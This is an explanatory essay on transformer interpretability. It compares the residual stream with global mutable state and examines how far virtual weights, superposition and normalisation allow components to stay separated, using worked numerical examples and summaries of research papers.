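# The residual stream, superposition and encapsulation in transformers

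## Encapsulation, shared state and how a transformer passes information

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all of today's large language models. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps one long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every part of the network takes its input from these lists and adds its output back to them, so the parts pass information to each other through storage they all share.

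Global mutable state is data that any part of a program can read and change at any time. Programmers have warned against it for some fifty years and recommend encapsulation instead, which means hiding a module's internals so that the rest of the system depends on it only through a stated interface. The residual stream resembles global mutable state, yet transformers work, and it is not obvious why. The comparison may be misleading. Training may also produce a substitute for encapsulation, in which only certain components use certain parts of the stream. Or transformers may work despite lacking encapsulation, as many large programs do.

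### Modules, interfaces and global variables

A module is a part of a program that someone can write, change and study while knowing little about the rest. Its interface is what the rest of the program may rely on, typically the names, inputs and outputs of its functions. Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) made the classic case for keeping interfaces small. The paper's example is a small program that takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

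Parnas divided this program up in two ways. In the flowchart design, each processing step is a module, and the steps work directly on the same tables in memory. In the information-hiding design, one module stores the lines, and the others have no access to the storage format. They get characters by calling a function, CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character c of word w in line r. If the lines no longer fit in memory, or if packing four characters into each machine word turns out to be a bad idea, every module of the flowchart design has to change, but in the information-hiding design only the module that stores the lines does. Parnas also thought the information-hiding design was easier to understand one module at a time, though he called this a subjective judgement and didn't measure it.

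Global variables take away this ability to look at one part at a time. Here is a short program in Python:

```python
rate = 20                  # global variable: the tax rate, in per cent

def with_tax(price):
    return price + price * rate // 100

def discounted(price):
    global rate            # the newly added line
    rate = 10              # the discount, in per cent
    return price - price * rate // 100

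print(with_tax(100))       # 120
print(discounted(100))     # 90
print(with_tax(100))       # 110
```

Without the line `global rate`, the `rate` inside `discounted` is a private variable, and the program prints 120, 90 and 120. Suppose a programmer adds the line, perhaps so that a receipt elsewhere can show the discount. `discounted` still returns the right price and passes its tests, but once it has run, `with_tax` returns the wrong amount, even though nobody has changed its code. To work out what `with_tax(100)` returns, a reader now has to know every function that might have run earlier, and in what order.

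William Wulf and Mary Shaw made the general argument against global variables in "Global variable considered harmful" (1973). WardsWiki's *Global Variables Considered Harmful*, a page that programmers wrote about the paper, summarizes the argument as four complaints. Procedures that modify variables other than their own cause surprises. The procedure that owns a variable cannot stop its sub-procedures from altering it. A new declaration can come between a variable's declaration and its use. And it is hard to control who shares access to what. The page also includes a good objection to the first complaint, which is that a shared variable does no harm if nobody can alter it after its creation. The trouble therefore comes from sharing and mutation together, which raises the question of how much of each a transformer has.

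### The parts of a transformer

A typical language model takes a sequence of tokens and, at each position, scores every token that might come next. The embedding is a table that turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Attention heads then move information between positions. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time: each neuron takes a weighted sum of the layer's input and applies a non-linear function to it. A block consists of several attention heads side by side, followed by an MLP layer, and a model stacks many blocks. After the last block, the unembedding turns the vector at each position into the scores. Here, "component" means an attention head, an MLP layer or a single MLP neuron.

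What connects all this is a running sum. At position $i$, after $n$ components have acted, the residual stream is

$$x_i = e_i + w_{1,i} + w_{2,i} + \dots + w_{n,i}$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at that position and $w_{k,i}$ is whatever component $k$ has added there. The stream does no computing of its own.

A transformer differs from the tax program in at least two ways. First, a component can only add to the stream, so no write replaces an earlier one the way `rate = 10` replaced 20. This protects less than the wiki's unalterable variable does, because a later component receives only the total, not the separate terms. Second, the order of reads and writes is more predictable than in most software. Heads in the same layer all read the same version of the stream, the MLP layer in that block reads the version after those heads have written, and this order is the same on every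 run.

### Read maps, write maps and virtual weights

Each component takes its input from the stream through a matrix called its read map and adds its output through another called its write map. An MLP layer with read map $R$, write map $W$ and non-linear function $f$ adds $W f(Rx)$ to the stream. An attention head has three read maps, which produce its queries, keys and values. The head takes the dot products of the query at the current position with the keys at this and earlier positions, turns them into weights that sum to one, averages the values with those weights, and adds the average to the current position through its write map. The queries and keys thus determine which positions the head takes information from, while the values determine what information it carries over.

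Each attention head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) gives 64 or 128 dimensions as common sizes for a head, and says a head is typically between a tenth and a hundredth as wide as the stream. Leaving aside a complication about scale, anything at right angles to the directions a head reads has no effect on it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so its neurons can together read every direction, although each neuron reads only one.

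Because reads and writes are both linear, one can skip the stream and compute the connection between two components directly. Take a stream with just two dimensions. Component A writes a number $a$ along the direction (1, 0). Component B reads along (0.6, 0.8), which means that it multiplies the two entries of the stream by 0.6 and 0.8 and adds the results. B receives $0.6a$, and the factor 0.6 is the virtual weight from A to B. For whole components the virtual weights form a matrix,

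$$V = R_B W_A$$

in which each entry gives the strength with which one output of A feeds one input of B. Elhage and colleagues point out that such weights link any pair of layers, however many others lie between. If $V$ is zero, nothing that A writes reaches B directly, though it may still arrive by way of a third component.

Now let a component C write a number $c$ along (0, 1). B receives $0.6a + 0.8c$. B's input has changed, much as the tax did, even though A's output and B's weights are the same as before. If B had read along (1, 0) instead, it would have received $a$ whatever number C wrote. The architecture therefore allows components to be separated but doesn't enforce it. Whether they are separated depends on which directions the matrices learn during training.

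Normalisation complicates the scale of what components read. Before each read, the models that Elhage and colleagues studied subtract the average of the stream's entries, divide by their standard deviation, and apply a learned scale and offset. Every step except the division is a fixed operation that can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The division depends on the whole vector, so a write that makes the centred stream longer shrinks what the next component reads in every direction, including directions that the write leaves alone. Strictly, then, no component's reading is wholly independent of what other components write. But the shrinking is uniform, so it preserves the proportions between the different things a component reads, and Elhage and colleagues treat it as a variable weight on each path through the model.

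### Why the stream has no preferred axes

The virtual weight of 0.6 came from the angle between A's write direction and B's read direction. If both directions rotate by ninety degrees, A writes along (0, 1), B reads along (−0.8, 0.6), and B still receives $0.6a$. The same is true in a full-sized model for any rotation $Q$ of the $d$-dimensional space. Replacing every write map $W$ with $QW$ and every read map $R$ with $RQ^\top$ leaves each product $RW$ unchanged, because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. The numbers in the stream change, but the model's behaviour does not. *ARO* (2026), a paper on methods for training large models, states this rule for a complete transformer, where the rotation must be applied together to all the matrices that read from or write to the stream. The rule holds exactly with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, because rotation preserves the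 vector's length.

Elhage and colleagues say that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that any one entry of its vector, such as the 17th, need not stand for anything. Neurons do have a privileged basis, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately.

Trained models fit this picture imperfectly, because individual coordinates do turn out to be special. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out normalisation and rounding errors as causes. They tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the usual algorithm for updating a model's weights in training, which rescales the update for each coordinate separately. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, uses a thought experiment to explain why Adam is suspected. If you rotate a network's parameters, train it, and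 then undo the rotation, plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) ran a version of this on a small matrix-fitting task. With the data and starting point fixed, a general rotation changed Adam's final matrix by about a third of its size, while the change for gradient descent stayed below one part in $10^{15}$. The rotated runs recovered the target no better or worse on average, so the effect of the axes looks like an accident of the training method. The task involved no transformer, so it supports the explanation only by analogy.

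A programmer can search a program's text for a variable name such as `rate`, but a subspace of the residual stream (a set of directions closed under addition and scaling, such as a line or a plane through the origin) has no name to search for. One can identify it only through the matrices that read and write it or through its effects. A subspace found in one model also does not carry over unchanged to another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained transformers of one architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the stream, based on evidence from a two-layer model and from Pythia-70m, a small language model. The proposal covers the activations but not the weight matrices, which do not match up in the same way.

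### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the previous token being "Harry". Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the residual stream, with the vector's component along that direction giving the feature's strength. The architecture does not guarantee this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of models through their internal mechanisms, and lists the linear representation of features among the field's core hypotheses.

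The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. A stream with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so any further feature must overlap with some of the others. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of each active feature that overlaps with it, an error called interference. This error can stay tolerable if the overlaps are slight and few features are active together. But if superposition is common, at best a minority of features can be encapsulated in the most obvious way, by giving each its own dimension.

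### The stream as memory and bandwidth

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a "communication channel" through which all layers pass information, and its dimensions as something like memory or bandwidth. They do not claim to be the first to notice this. They say the stream is wide enough for components to send different information to different recipients through different subspaces. Attention heads can do this most easily because their maps are narrow enough to write to entirely separate subspaces. Information written to a subspace stays there until another component deletes it.

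The clearest example is a pair of heads that complete repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, later, "Harry" again. In an early layer, one head adds to the stream at each position a record of the previous token. The stream at "Potter" then records that "Harry" came before it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, reads these records through its key map. At the second "Harry", its query matches the key at "Potter", and the head copies "Potter" forward as the prediction. The two heads share no parameters and communicate only through the stream. For the pair to work, the later head's key map has to read the directions that the earlier head's write map uses. This requirement is a good part of what programmers mean by an interface. A correction to the paper adds that two of the induction heads in the model also rely on a head that attends to several preceding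 tokens, so they do not depend on a single earlier head.

Demand for the residual stream's bandwidth looks heavy. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model with four MLP neurons per stream dimension in every layer, the earlier layers have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers have about the same number. However, Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the embedding and unembedding matrices mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to each other.

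The evidence for deletion is thinner. Some MLP neurons have write directions almost opposite to their read directions, so they read a quantity and add back its negative. Some attention heads do something similar at the current token. Elhage and colleagues call these "hints" of memory management and say the deletion may happen only under certain conditions. The paper's detailed analyses cover only models with at most two layers and no MLPs, so in 2021 the idea that large models have crowded bandwidth and clean it up was mostly an inference from the architecture. If deletion does happen, it also makes the deleting component depend on the one whose write it cancels, because its maps must match the direction of that write. If the direction changed, the old clean-up would add clutter.

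### Four tests for an interface

Parnas noted that his two designs could be identical once assembled into machine code. The difference between them lay in the documents that people use to understand and change the program. A trained transformer has no such documents, only the runnable form, a set of matrices in which nothing marks a subspace as private. The only evidence that a subspace serves as an interface is how the components use it.

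The four tests below make this possible to check. They translate the software idea for this comparison. Neither Parnas nor Elhage and colleagues state them, and someone else might reasonably define them differently.

1. Restricted access: only the intended parts read the subspace or write to it.
2. Sufficiency: what the reader needs from the writer passes through the subspace.
3. Non-interference: other traffic in the stream does not change what the reader takes from the subspace.
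4. Stability: the subspace means the same thing across inputs and layers.

Restricted access to a subspace corresponds to a private variable in software. One can look for it in the virtual weights by checking whether components outside the group that uses the subspace write nothing into it and read nothing from it. This is possible because attention heads have narrow read and write maps. MLP layers have wide read maps, so in real models the restriction is unlikely to hold exactly and will be a matter of degree.

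A subspace can be private but not sufficient if some of the writer's information reaches the reader by another route. Replacing the subspace's contents with those from a different input, while leaving the rest of the stream unchanged, tests for sufficiency. If the subspace is sufficient, the reader's output should change as if the writer had processed that other input.

Restricted access and non-interference can each hold without the other. Restricted access depends on the weights, whereas non-interference also depends on which features are active together in actual text. In superposition, a component outside the exchange can alter the reading by writing to a neighbouring, overlapping direction, and normalisation lets any large write alter the reading's scale. Conversely, an outside component may have a sizeable virtual weight into the subspace but cause no interference because it is never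 active on the inputs where the reader matters.

A programmer can call CHAR(r,w,c) on any line and get a character back because the interface is stable. A direction that represents the previous token in English prose but something else in computer code would be a poor interface, even if it were private. So would a direction whose meaning changes between an early layer and a late one, which can easily happen when any component in between may add to it or cancel it. The freedom to rotate the stream does not prevent stability, since a rotation turns all the layers of a model together. It does mean that a second model trained from a different start cannot be expected to have the same subspace in the same coordinates, but the test does not require this.

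## What a shared vector can and cannot keep separate

A transformer's architecture gives some separation before any training happens, and simple arithmetic limits how much more training can add.

### Where the comparison with global state breaks down

The residual stream is a little safer than a global variable because components only add to it. If Python had allowed only additions to `rate` in the tax program, `discounted` would have left 30 there instead of 10, and `with_tax(100)` would have returned 130, which is just as wrong. But a later function that knew how much had been added could subtract the 10, whereas an overwritten value is lost unless the program kept a copy.

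The fixed order of the layers also rules out many connections. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers often study because of its size, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Those 144 heads form 20,592 ordered pairs, but the first head is in an earlier layer than the second in only 9,504 of them. In a single pass, then, the first head can influence the second in fewer than half of the pairs, whereas someone debugging a large program with global variables can rarely rule out so many connections.

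Each token position also has its own stream. Only attention heads read across positions, and they cannot read every version of an earlier position's stream. The essay *information flow in transformers*, by nostalgebraist, explains this limit as a set of rules for a programmer. In this analogy, the model is a long function that runs once for each word and stores its state in a row of memory blocks, roughly one per layer. Every block has a cell for each position. The function must visit each block exactly once, in order. On each visit, it writes to the cell for its own position, then reads that cell and the cells of all earlier positions in the same block. In a real model, these blocks hold the keys and values that attention heads compute from the stream.

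Suppose the text so far is "Fido is a". When the function runs at "a", the first block gives it a record of "Fido" that the function made before using information from any other word. If the model is generating text one word at a time, it has already finished its run at "Fido", and the deeper blocks hold far more processed information about that word. But the function can't read what it computed at a given depth for "Fido" until it reaches that depth at "a".

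The essay by nostalgebraist argues that these rules exist to make training fast, so the analogy with programming principles such as "separation of concerns" and "no global variables" is misleading. During training the whole text is available in advance, so a computer can process every position at once, one layer at a time. This works only if no position needs a result that another position has not reached yet. If the early layers at "a" could read deep results from "Fido", the computer would have to finish "Fido" first, as it does with older recurrent networks.

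The rules do little for encapsulation because they depend on depth and position, not on content. If one head in a layer handles quotation marks and another handles names, both have access to exactly the same stream. The rules also hold back only the results of deeper layers. Whatever an early component added at "Fido" remains in the sum, and every later layer can read it there unless something cancels it. Any separation by subject matter has to come from the matrices.

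### When two components are exactly separate

A reader B is exactly separate from a writer A, apart from routes through other components, when every virtual weight between them is zero:

$$R_B W_A = 0$$

If B is an attention head, this must hold for its query, key and value maps alike.

Take a stream with four dimensions and four writers. Each writer sends one number by adding that number times its own direction:

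- writer 1: (1, 1, 1, 1)/2
- writer 2: (1, 1, −1, −1)/2
- writer 3: (1, −1, 1, −1)/2
- writer 4: (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

These directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. If the writers send 2, 1, 0 and 5, the stream holds (4, −1, −2, 3), and none of its entries matches a number that was sent. But a reader that takes the dot product with writer 4's direction gets (4 + 1 + 2 + 3)/2 = 5, and readers along the other directions get 2, 1 and 0. If writer 1 sent 200 instead of 2, the reader for writer 4 would still get 5. The writers don't interfere with each other, even though each one uses all four entries of the stream.

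In four dimensions, a fifth writer cannot have a direction perpendicular to the other four. The squared overlaps of a unit-length direction with four perpendicular directions always add up to 1, so at least one overlap is $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ or more in absolute value. The direction (1, 0, 0, 0) spreads the interference evenly, with an overlap of 0.5 on each. If the fifth writer sends 6, the four readers get 5, 4, 3 and 8 instead of 2, 1, 0 and 5. The fifth writer could also reuse writer 1's direction, which would corrupt that channel and leave the other three intact.

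Rearranging the first four directions to make room helps, but only up to a point. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give the general limit, called the Welch bound. Among $n$ unit-length directions in $d$ dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

which is 0.25 for five directions in four dimensions.

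Two writers can overlap without interfering. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) stress in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the dot product of one feature's read direction and another feature's write direction must be small. Suppose A writes along (1, 0) and C writes along (0.6, 0.8), an overlap of 0.6. A reader along (1, −0.75) receives 1 for every unit that A sends and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for every unit that C sends. A reader along (0, 1.25) receives only C's number. The separation is exact even though the writes are not perpendicular. However, both read directions now have length 1.25 instead of 1, which makes them more sensitive to anything else in the stream.

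No choice of read directions can keep five writers fully separate in a four-dimensional stream, though. Full separation would require the five-by-five table of dot products between read and write directions to be the identity matrix, which has rank five, but the table's rank is at most four because the directions have only four components.

### Counting the room in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions. Each of the model's 144 heads can write to as many as 64 dimensions, for a total of 9,216, and each of its 36,864 MLP neurons writes along one direction. That makes 46,080 write directions, or 60 for every dimension of the stream. The 12 heads of a single layer would fill the stream if their outputs never overlapped (12 × 64 = 768), leaving no room for the other 11 layers, the neurons or the embedding.

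One component can still be isolated from a great many others. If its read map takes in 64 of the 768 dimensions, any number of components can write to the other 704 without affecting it. But 46,080 writers are too many for all of them to have private channels at once, where each has a reader that receives only that writer's output. Not all of them need one, since some presumably write related information for the same readers. Dimensions may also become free again if a later head deletes what an earlier one wrote.

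Chance alone gives partial separation. A read map that took in a random 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional residual stream would pick up, on average, a twelfth of the squared length of any vector a component writes. If two components in a trained model are much better separated than that, training probably caused the separation.

### How normalisation couples every component

A write can change a reading even when its dot product with the reader's direction is zero, because normalisation rescales the whole stream. Suppose the centred stream has length 10, and a component adds a write of length 7.5 at right angles to it. The new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 7.5^2} = 12.5$, so any reading along a direction at right angles to the write falls to 10/12.5, or 80%, of its earlier value.

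The readings stay in proportion to one another, but the step after a reading often does not preserve those proportions. A neuron with a bias of −0.9 is active when its reading is 1.0 and inactive when it is 0.8. In an attention head, if the large write is present at both the current and the earlier positions, queries and keys both shrink to 80% and their dot products to 64%, so the head spreads its attention more evenly. If the dot products at two positions were originally 4 and 2, the attention weights change from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.78 and 0.22.

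Some neurons in trained models affect the output mainly by lengthening the residual stream vector. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies such neurons in GPT-2 small and LLaMA2 7B. They write mostly into directions that the unembedding barely reads, so they hardly favour one next token over another. The final normalization then scales the longer vector down, which shrinks the scores of all tokens together and makes the prediction less confident.

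*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) includes a good control for this explanation. When the researchers disabled three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium, the entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, fell by more than 3%, while the prediction loss changed by only 0.1%. In a version of the model without normalisation, disabling the neurons changed neither number. The 3% change is small and may even be useful to the model, but a check of virtual weights alone would miss it.

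### Five features in two dimensions

Any given text contains few of the features a model could represent. Superposition relies on this, whereas the counting above treats every write as if it might occur at any time.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features through a narrower vector and then rebuild the list. Each feature is a number that is zero with some set probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network turns the list $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and tries to recover it:

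$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a learned bias. The network writes feature $i$ along column $i$ of $W$ and reads it along the same direction. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on more important features.

With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version of the network without the ReLU always kept the 5 most important features and dropped the others. The ReLU network did the same when the features were active all the time. As the features became sparser, it kept more than five, at first by storing the less important ones in pairs that point in opposite directions.

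The pairs are the simplest case that shows why sparsity matters. Suppose two features share one dimension, one adding +1 and the other −1, and each is active independently with probability $p$. The ReLU network recovers both correctly unless they are active together, when they cancel and it misses both. Shi and colleagues calculate a total expected error of $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for a network that stores one feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the other, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.05$, the errors are 0.005 and 0.05. The ReLU is essential because a linear readout can never explain more than half of either feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

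Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, in two dimensions, and the five feature directions formed a regular pentagon. If the directions have length 1, neighbouring ones overlap by cos 72° = 0.31 and non-neighbouring ones by cos 144° = −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative overlaps, and a bias of −0.31 cancels the positive overlap from one active neighbour. The table gives the network's output when each active feature has strength 1, with the features numbered around the pentagon.

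| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers the right one, but the bias subtracts 0.31 from its value. The trained network compensates by using longer directions. With directions of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a full-strength feature would come out at about 1, but a weak one, at strength 0.3 for example, would still come out as zero.

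In the last row, features 1 and 3 each lower the other's reading from 1 to 0.19, and the bias pushes both below zero, so the network misses both. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 from each. The bias cancels only one of those contributions, so the network wrongly reports feature 2 as active. If the features are independent and either on or off, exactly two non-neighbouring features are active on about 1.1% of inputs. On about 98% of inputs, at most one feature is active, and the network identifies any active feature correctly.

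Some exact separation survives in the larger toy networks. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features often sorted themselves into small groups, such as pairs, triangles and pentagons, that occupy perpendicular subspaces. Features interfere within a group but not between groups, so each group is somewhat like a well-isolated module in a program. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is partly peculiar to their setup, and findings by Shi and colleagues support this. They report that a slightly different training objective produces one large overlapping block, and that correlated features produce clusters and rings.

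### How much noise to expect

Nobody can draw the pentagon of a full-sized model, but a rough estimate is possible if the feature directions are random. The squared overlap between two random unit-length directions in $d$ dimensions averages $1/d$. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, their contributions to a reading have random signs, so their squares add, and the typical error is

$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

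With one other active feature in four dimensions, this gives 0.5, the same as for the fifth writer. With 20 others, it gives 0.16 in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions and 0.07 in a stream of 4,096.

The formula does not include the total number of features, but that number matters when a model must avoid false alarms. Suppose GPT-2 small stored a million features, and a feature counted as present when its reading exceeded 0.5. If 20 features were active and the errors roughly followed a normal distribution, about a thousand absent features would pass that threshold on any given input. At a width of 4,096, almost none would.

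Training can improve on random directions by placing features that often occur together at right angles and letting features that rarely occur together share a direction. It can also leave interference weights, which are virtual weights between unrelated features.

Garg and colleagues require one fixed set of linear readers to recover every feature to within a fixed error for every possible combination of $k$ active features, which is stricter than requiring a small typical error. In the worst combination, all the overlaps have the same sign, so the error grows like $k/\sqrt{d}$ and the width $d$ has to grow roughly as $k^2$. They prove that this quadratic growth is nearly unavoidable, even when the read directions can differ from the write directions, and that giving each reader a bias and a non-linearity changes little. A procedure that solves for all the active features at once needs a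 width that grows only in proportion to $k$, apart from logarithmic factors. But it has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, which takes much more computation than one read by an attention head or a neuron.

Superposition therefore replaces exact separation with separation that holds on typical sparse inputs, which nobody can verify from the weights alone.

### Computing with overlapping features

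Components also have to compute new features from the ones they read, and the results must be accurate enough for the next component to use. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) studies a simple version of this problem, in which a network must compute the AND of every pair of $m$ true-or-false features. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, computing ReLU($x_1 + x_2 − 1$), so 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

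Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. The average of the neurons connected to both features in a pair approximates the AND of that pair. If both features are active, all of those neurons fire. Otherwise, a few may fire because of other active features, but this is rare when inputs are sparse, and averaging reduces the effect. Even when the inputs overlap, the number of neurons grows only as about $\sqrt{m}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues note that in the simplest version, where the inputs do not overlap, the logarithmic factor is about 25 billion for a million features. The result therefore shows what is possible in principle but doesn't predict the size of real layers.

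Hänni and colleagues also show that some ways of representing a feature are too weak for the next layer to compute with reliably. Researchers often count a feature as linearly represented if a flat boundary separates the inputs that have it from those that don't. But the gap on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily thin, and then for some pairs of features, no single MLP layer can make their AND separable in the same way. If a linear reader can recover each feature's value to within a small fixed error, the next layer can compute with it. Even small errors build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues' deep construction adds correction layers that round the values back towards 0 and 1. With these, a network of width $d$ can imitate sparse true-or-false circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$, though they give only a proof sketch.

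Storing $m'$ features takes a width of only about $\log m'$, but Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing them takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons, so $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. Their counting argument assumes a fixed network design that can compute any ordered list of $m'$ ANDs, depending on its weights. Specifying one such list takes about $m' \log m'$ bits, which the weights have to hold, and a few $n \times n$ matrices hold on the order of $n^2$ bits. The bound applies to a design that must handle every list, so a network specialised for one function might need fewer neurons.

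Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to this limit, and part of it looks a lot like encapsulation. When each input affects only a few outputs, the network routes each output's inputs to a "computational channel" and computes the output there. The channels overlap, so they are not private in the sense of a zero product, but each is used to compute only one output. In later experiments, such channels appeared in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent.

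Whether training generally finds such solutions is less clear, and Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over one example. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than the strategy of handling 50 features and dropping the other 50, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the residual connection and the embedding had together added a linear mixture of the features to the target. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared, so it had come from overlap in the shared vector rather than from extra computation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later removed the residual connection. Trained on squared error, the network again handled only half of the features. It did share its neurons when the loss penalized large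 errors more heavily, with 5 to 7 of them serving each feature.

### Do linear readers force features into fixed subspaces?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture guarantees stability. The unembedding reads the stream linearly, and so do attention heads once their attention weights are fixed. They conclude that any feature passing through such a reader must lie in an "invariant subspace", the same set of directions in every context. The information that a text is about France would then lie in the same directions whether the text mentions "France" or "the country of the Eiffel Tower". If they are right, nobody would need to test features read this way for stability.

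Suppose the dot product of a fixed vector $w$ with the stream gives the feature's value in every context. Any two contexts with the same value then have the same dot product with $w$, so the difference between their streams is perpendicular to $w$. Reading the stream with $w$ therefore cannot detect this difference. The proposed conclusion is that the information about the feature lies in a subspace that depends on $w$ and not on the context.

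Saurez and colleagues assume most of their theorem's conclusion. They restrict the theorem to features that one fixed linear readout recovers exactly in every context, which amounts to assuming that a single direction works everywhere. In superposition, readouts are only approximate, so the subspace would be approximately invariant at best.

A more serious problem is that the theorem covers only the direction in which a component reads a feature, not the directions in which others write it. Suppose one component signals France by adding 1 along (1, 0), and another component, active in different contexts, signals it by adding 1 along (0, 1). A reader along (1, 1) receives 1 either way, so the premise holds, yet the two writes are perpendicular. The proof divides the stream into a part relevant to the feature and a remainder, and wrongly assumes that this division is unique. Moving any vector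 perpendicular to $w$ from one part to the other leaves the reading unchanged. For the same reason, the theorem does not support the further claim that the model's representation of the word "France" gives the direction of the France feature. Garg and colleagues keep read and write directions separate for this reason.

The theorem also covers only some of the components that read a transformer's residual stream. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features which determine where a head attends, through its queries and keys, may behave differently. MLP neurons read linearly but then apply a non-linear function, so different neurons could respond to different forms of the same feature, and a later component could combine their outputs. The theorem also leaves out normalisation, although GPT-2 and the Llama models normalise the stream before the unembedding. This omission matters less, because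 normalisation changes the scale of a reading but not its direction.

Their experiments give the idea some support. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear unembedding. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear reader trained on the same internal vectors reached only about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and then the linear reader succeeded too. This suggests that a model with a non-linear reader is under less pressure to store information in a linearly readable form, at least on this small task. The experiments don't test whether linear readers make different writers use the same direction.

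Evidence from language models bears on that more directly. In 86% to 98% of attention heads in Llama 3 8B, depending on the dataset, the vector for a class name such as "France" was closer to the average vector for indirect descriptions of that class than to those for other classes. A classifier that used only the class-name vectors sorted indirect descriptions of six kinds of animal with 84% accuracy in Llama and 25% in GPT-2 small, compared with 17% for guessing. Both models' accuracies are for the best single head, so they make the method look better than it would with a typical head. The weak result for GPT-2 small doesn't refute the theorem, because that model also did poorly on the same task when the researchers scored its own text predictions, and it may not represent the classes well. The Llama result shows that related writes often align in a larger model, which the theorem neither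 requires nor explains.

The architecture guarantees that a head reads the same subspaces on every input, up to the rescaling by normalisation, because its read maps are fixed. Two components may still write the same information in different directions, and we can only find out whether they do by examining a trained model's weights and activations.

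## Unintended connections between features, measured in small models

A trained model's weights would be difficult to read even for someone who knew every feature and its direction. That person could compute the virtual weight between any two features, but all these connections share one narrow stream. Between 1,000 features in an early layer and 1,000 in a later one there are a million virtual weights, and if the stream has 100 dimensions, only 200,000 numbers determine them all. Training cannot set each virtual weight separately, so making the useful ones large also creates nonzero weights between unrelated features.

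Suppose an early layer writes along (1, 0) when the text is French and along (0.6, 0.8) when the text is Python code. A later neuron, which raises the scores of accented letters, reads along (1, 0). The neuron's virtual weight from the French feature is 1, and its virtual weight from the Python feature is 0.6. A bias of −0.6 keeps the neuron inactive on Python code, so it doesn't raise the scores of accented letters there, but the weights still contain a strong connection from Python code to accented letters.

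In a model with superposition, a search for connected features returns almost every pair, so even a complete list of features would not be enough to find the boundaries between modules.

### The toy network as a circuit

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, studied the problem in the toy network that squeezes features through a narrow vector and rebuilds them. They read that network as a very simple circuit, in which each input feature should connect to the matching output feature and to nothing else. Substituting the network's first equation into its second gives

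$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ux + b), \qquad U = W^\top W$$

Each entry of $U$ is the virtual weight between two features, and the ideal $U$ is the identity matrix. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, $U$ has 100 diagonal entries, which the circuit uses, and 9,900 off-diagonal entries. Any nonzero off-diagonal entry is an unintended connection, like the 0.31 between neighbours in the pentagon.

Interference weights are harder to define in general, and Olah and colleagues compare several candidate definitions. One starts from the weights that a larger network would have if every feature had its own dimension, and counts any departure from them as interference. Another sets each virtual weight to zero in turn and measures the change in the loss, the error that training minimises. A weight is interference if removing it does not raise the loss.

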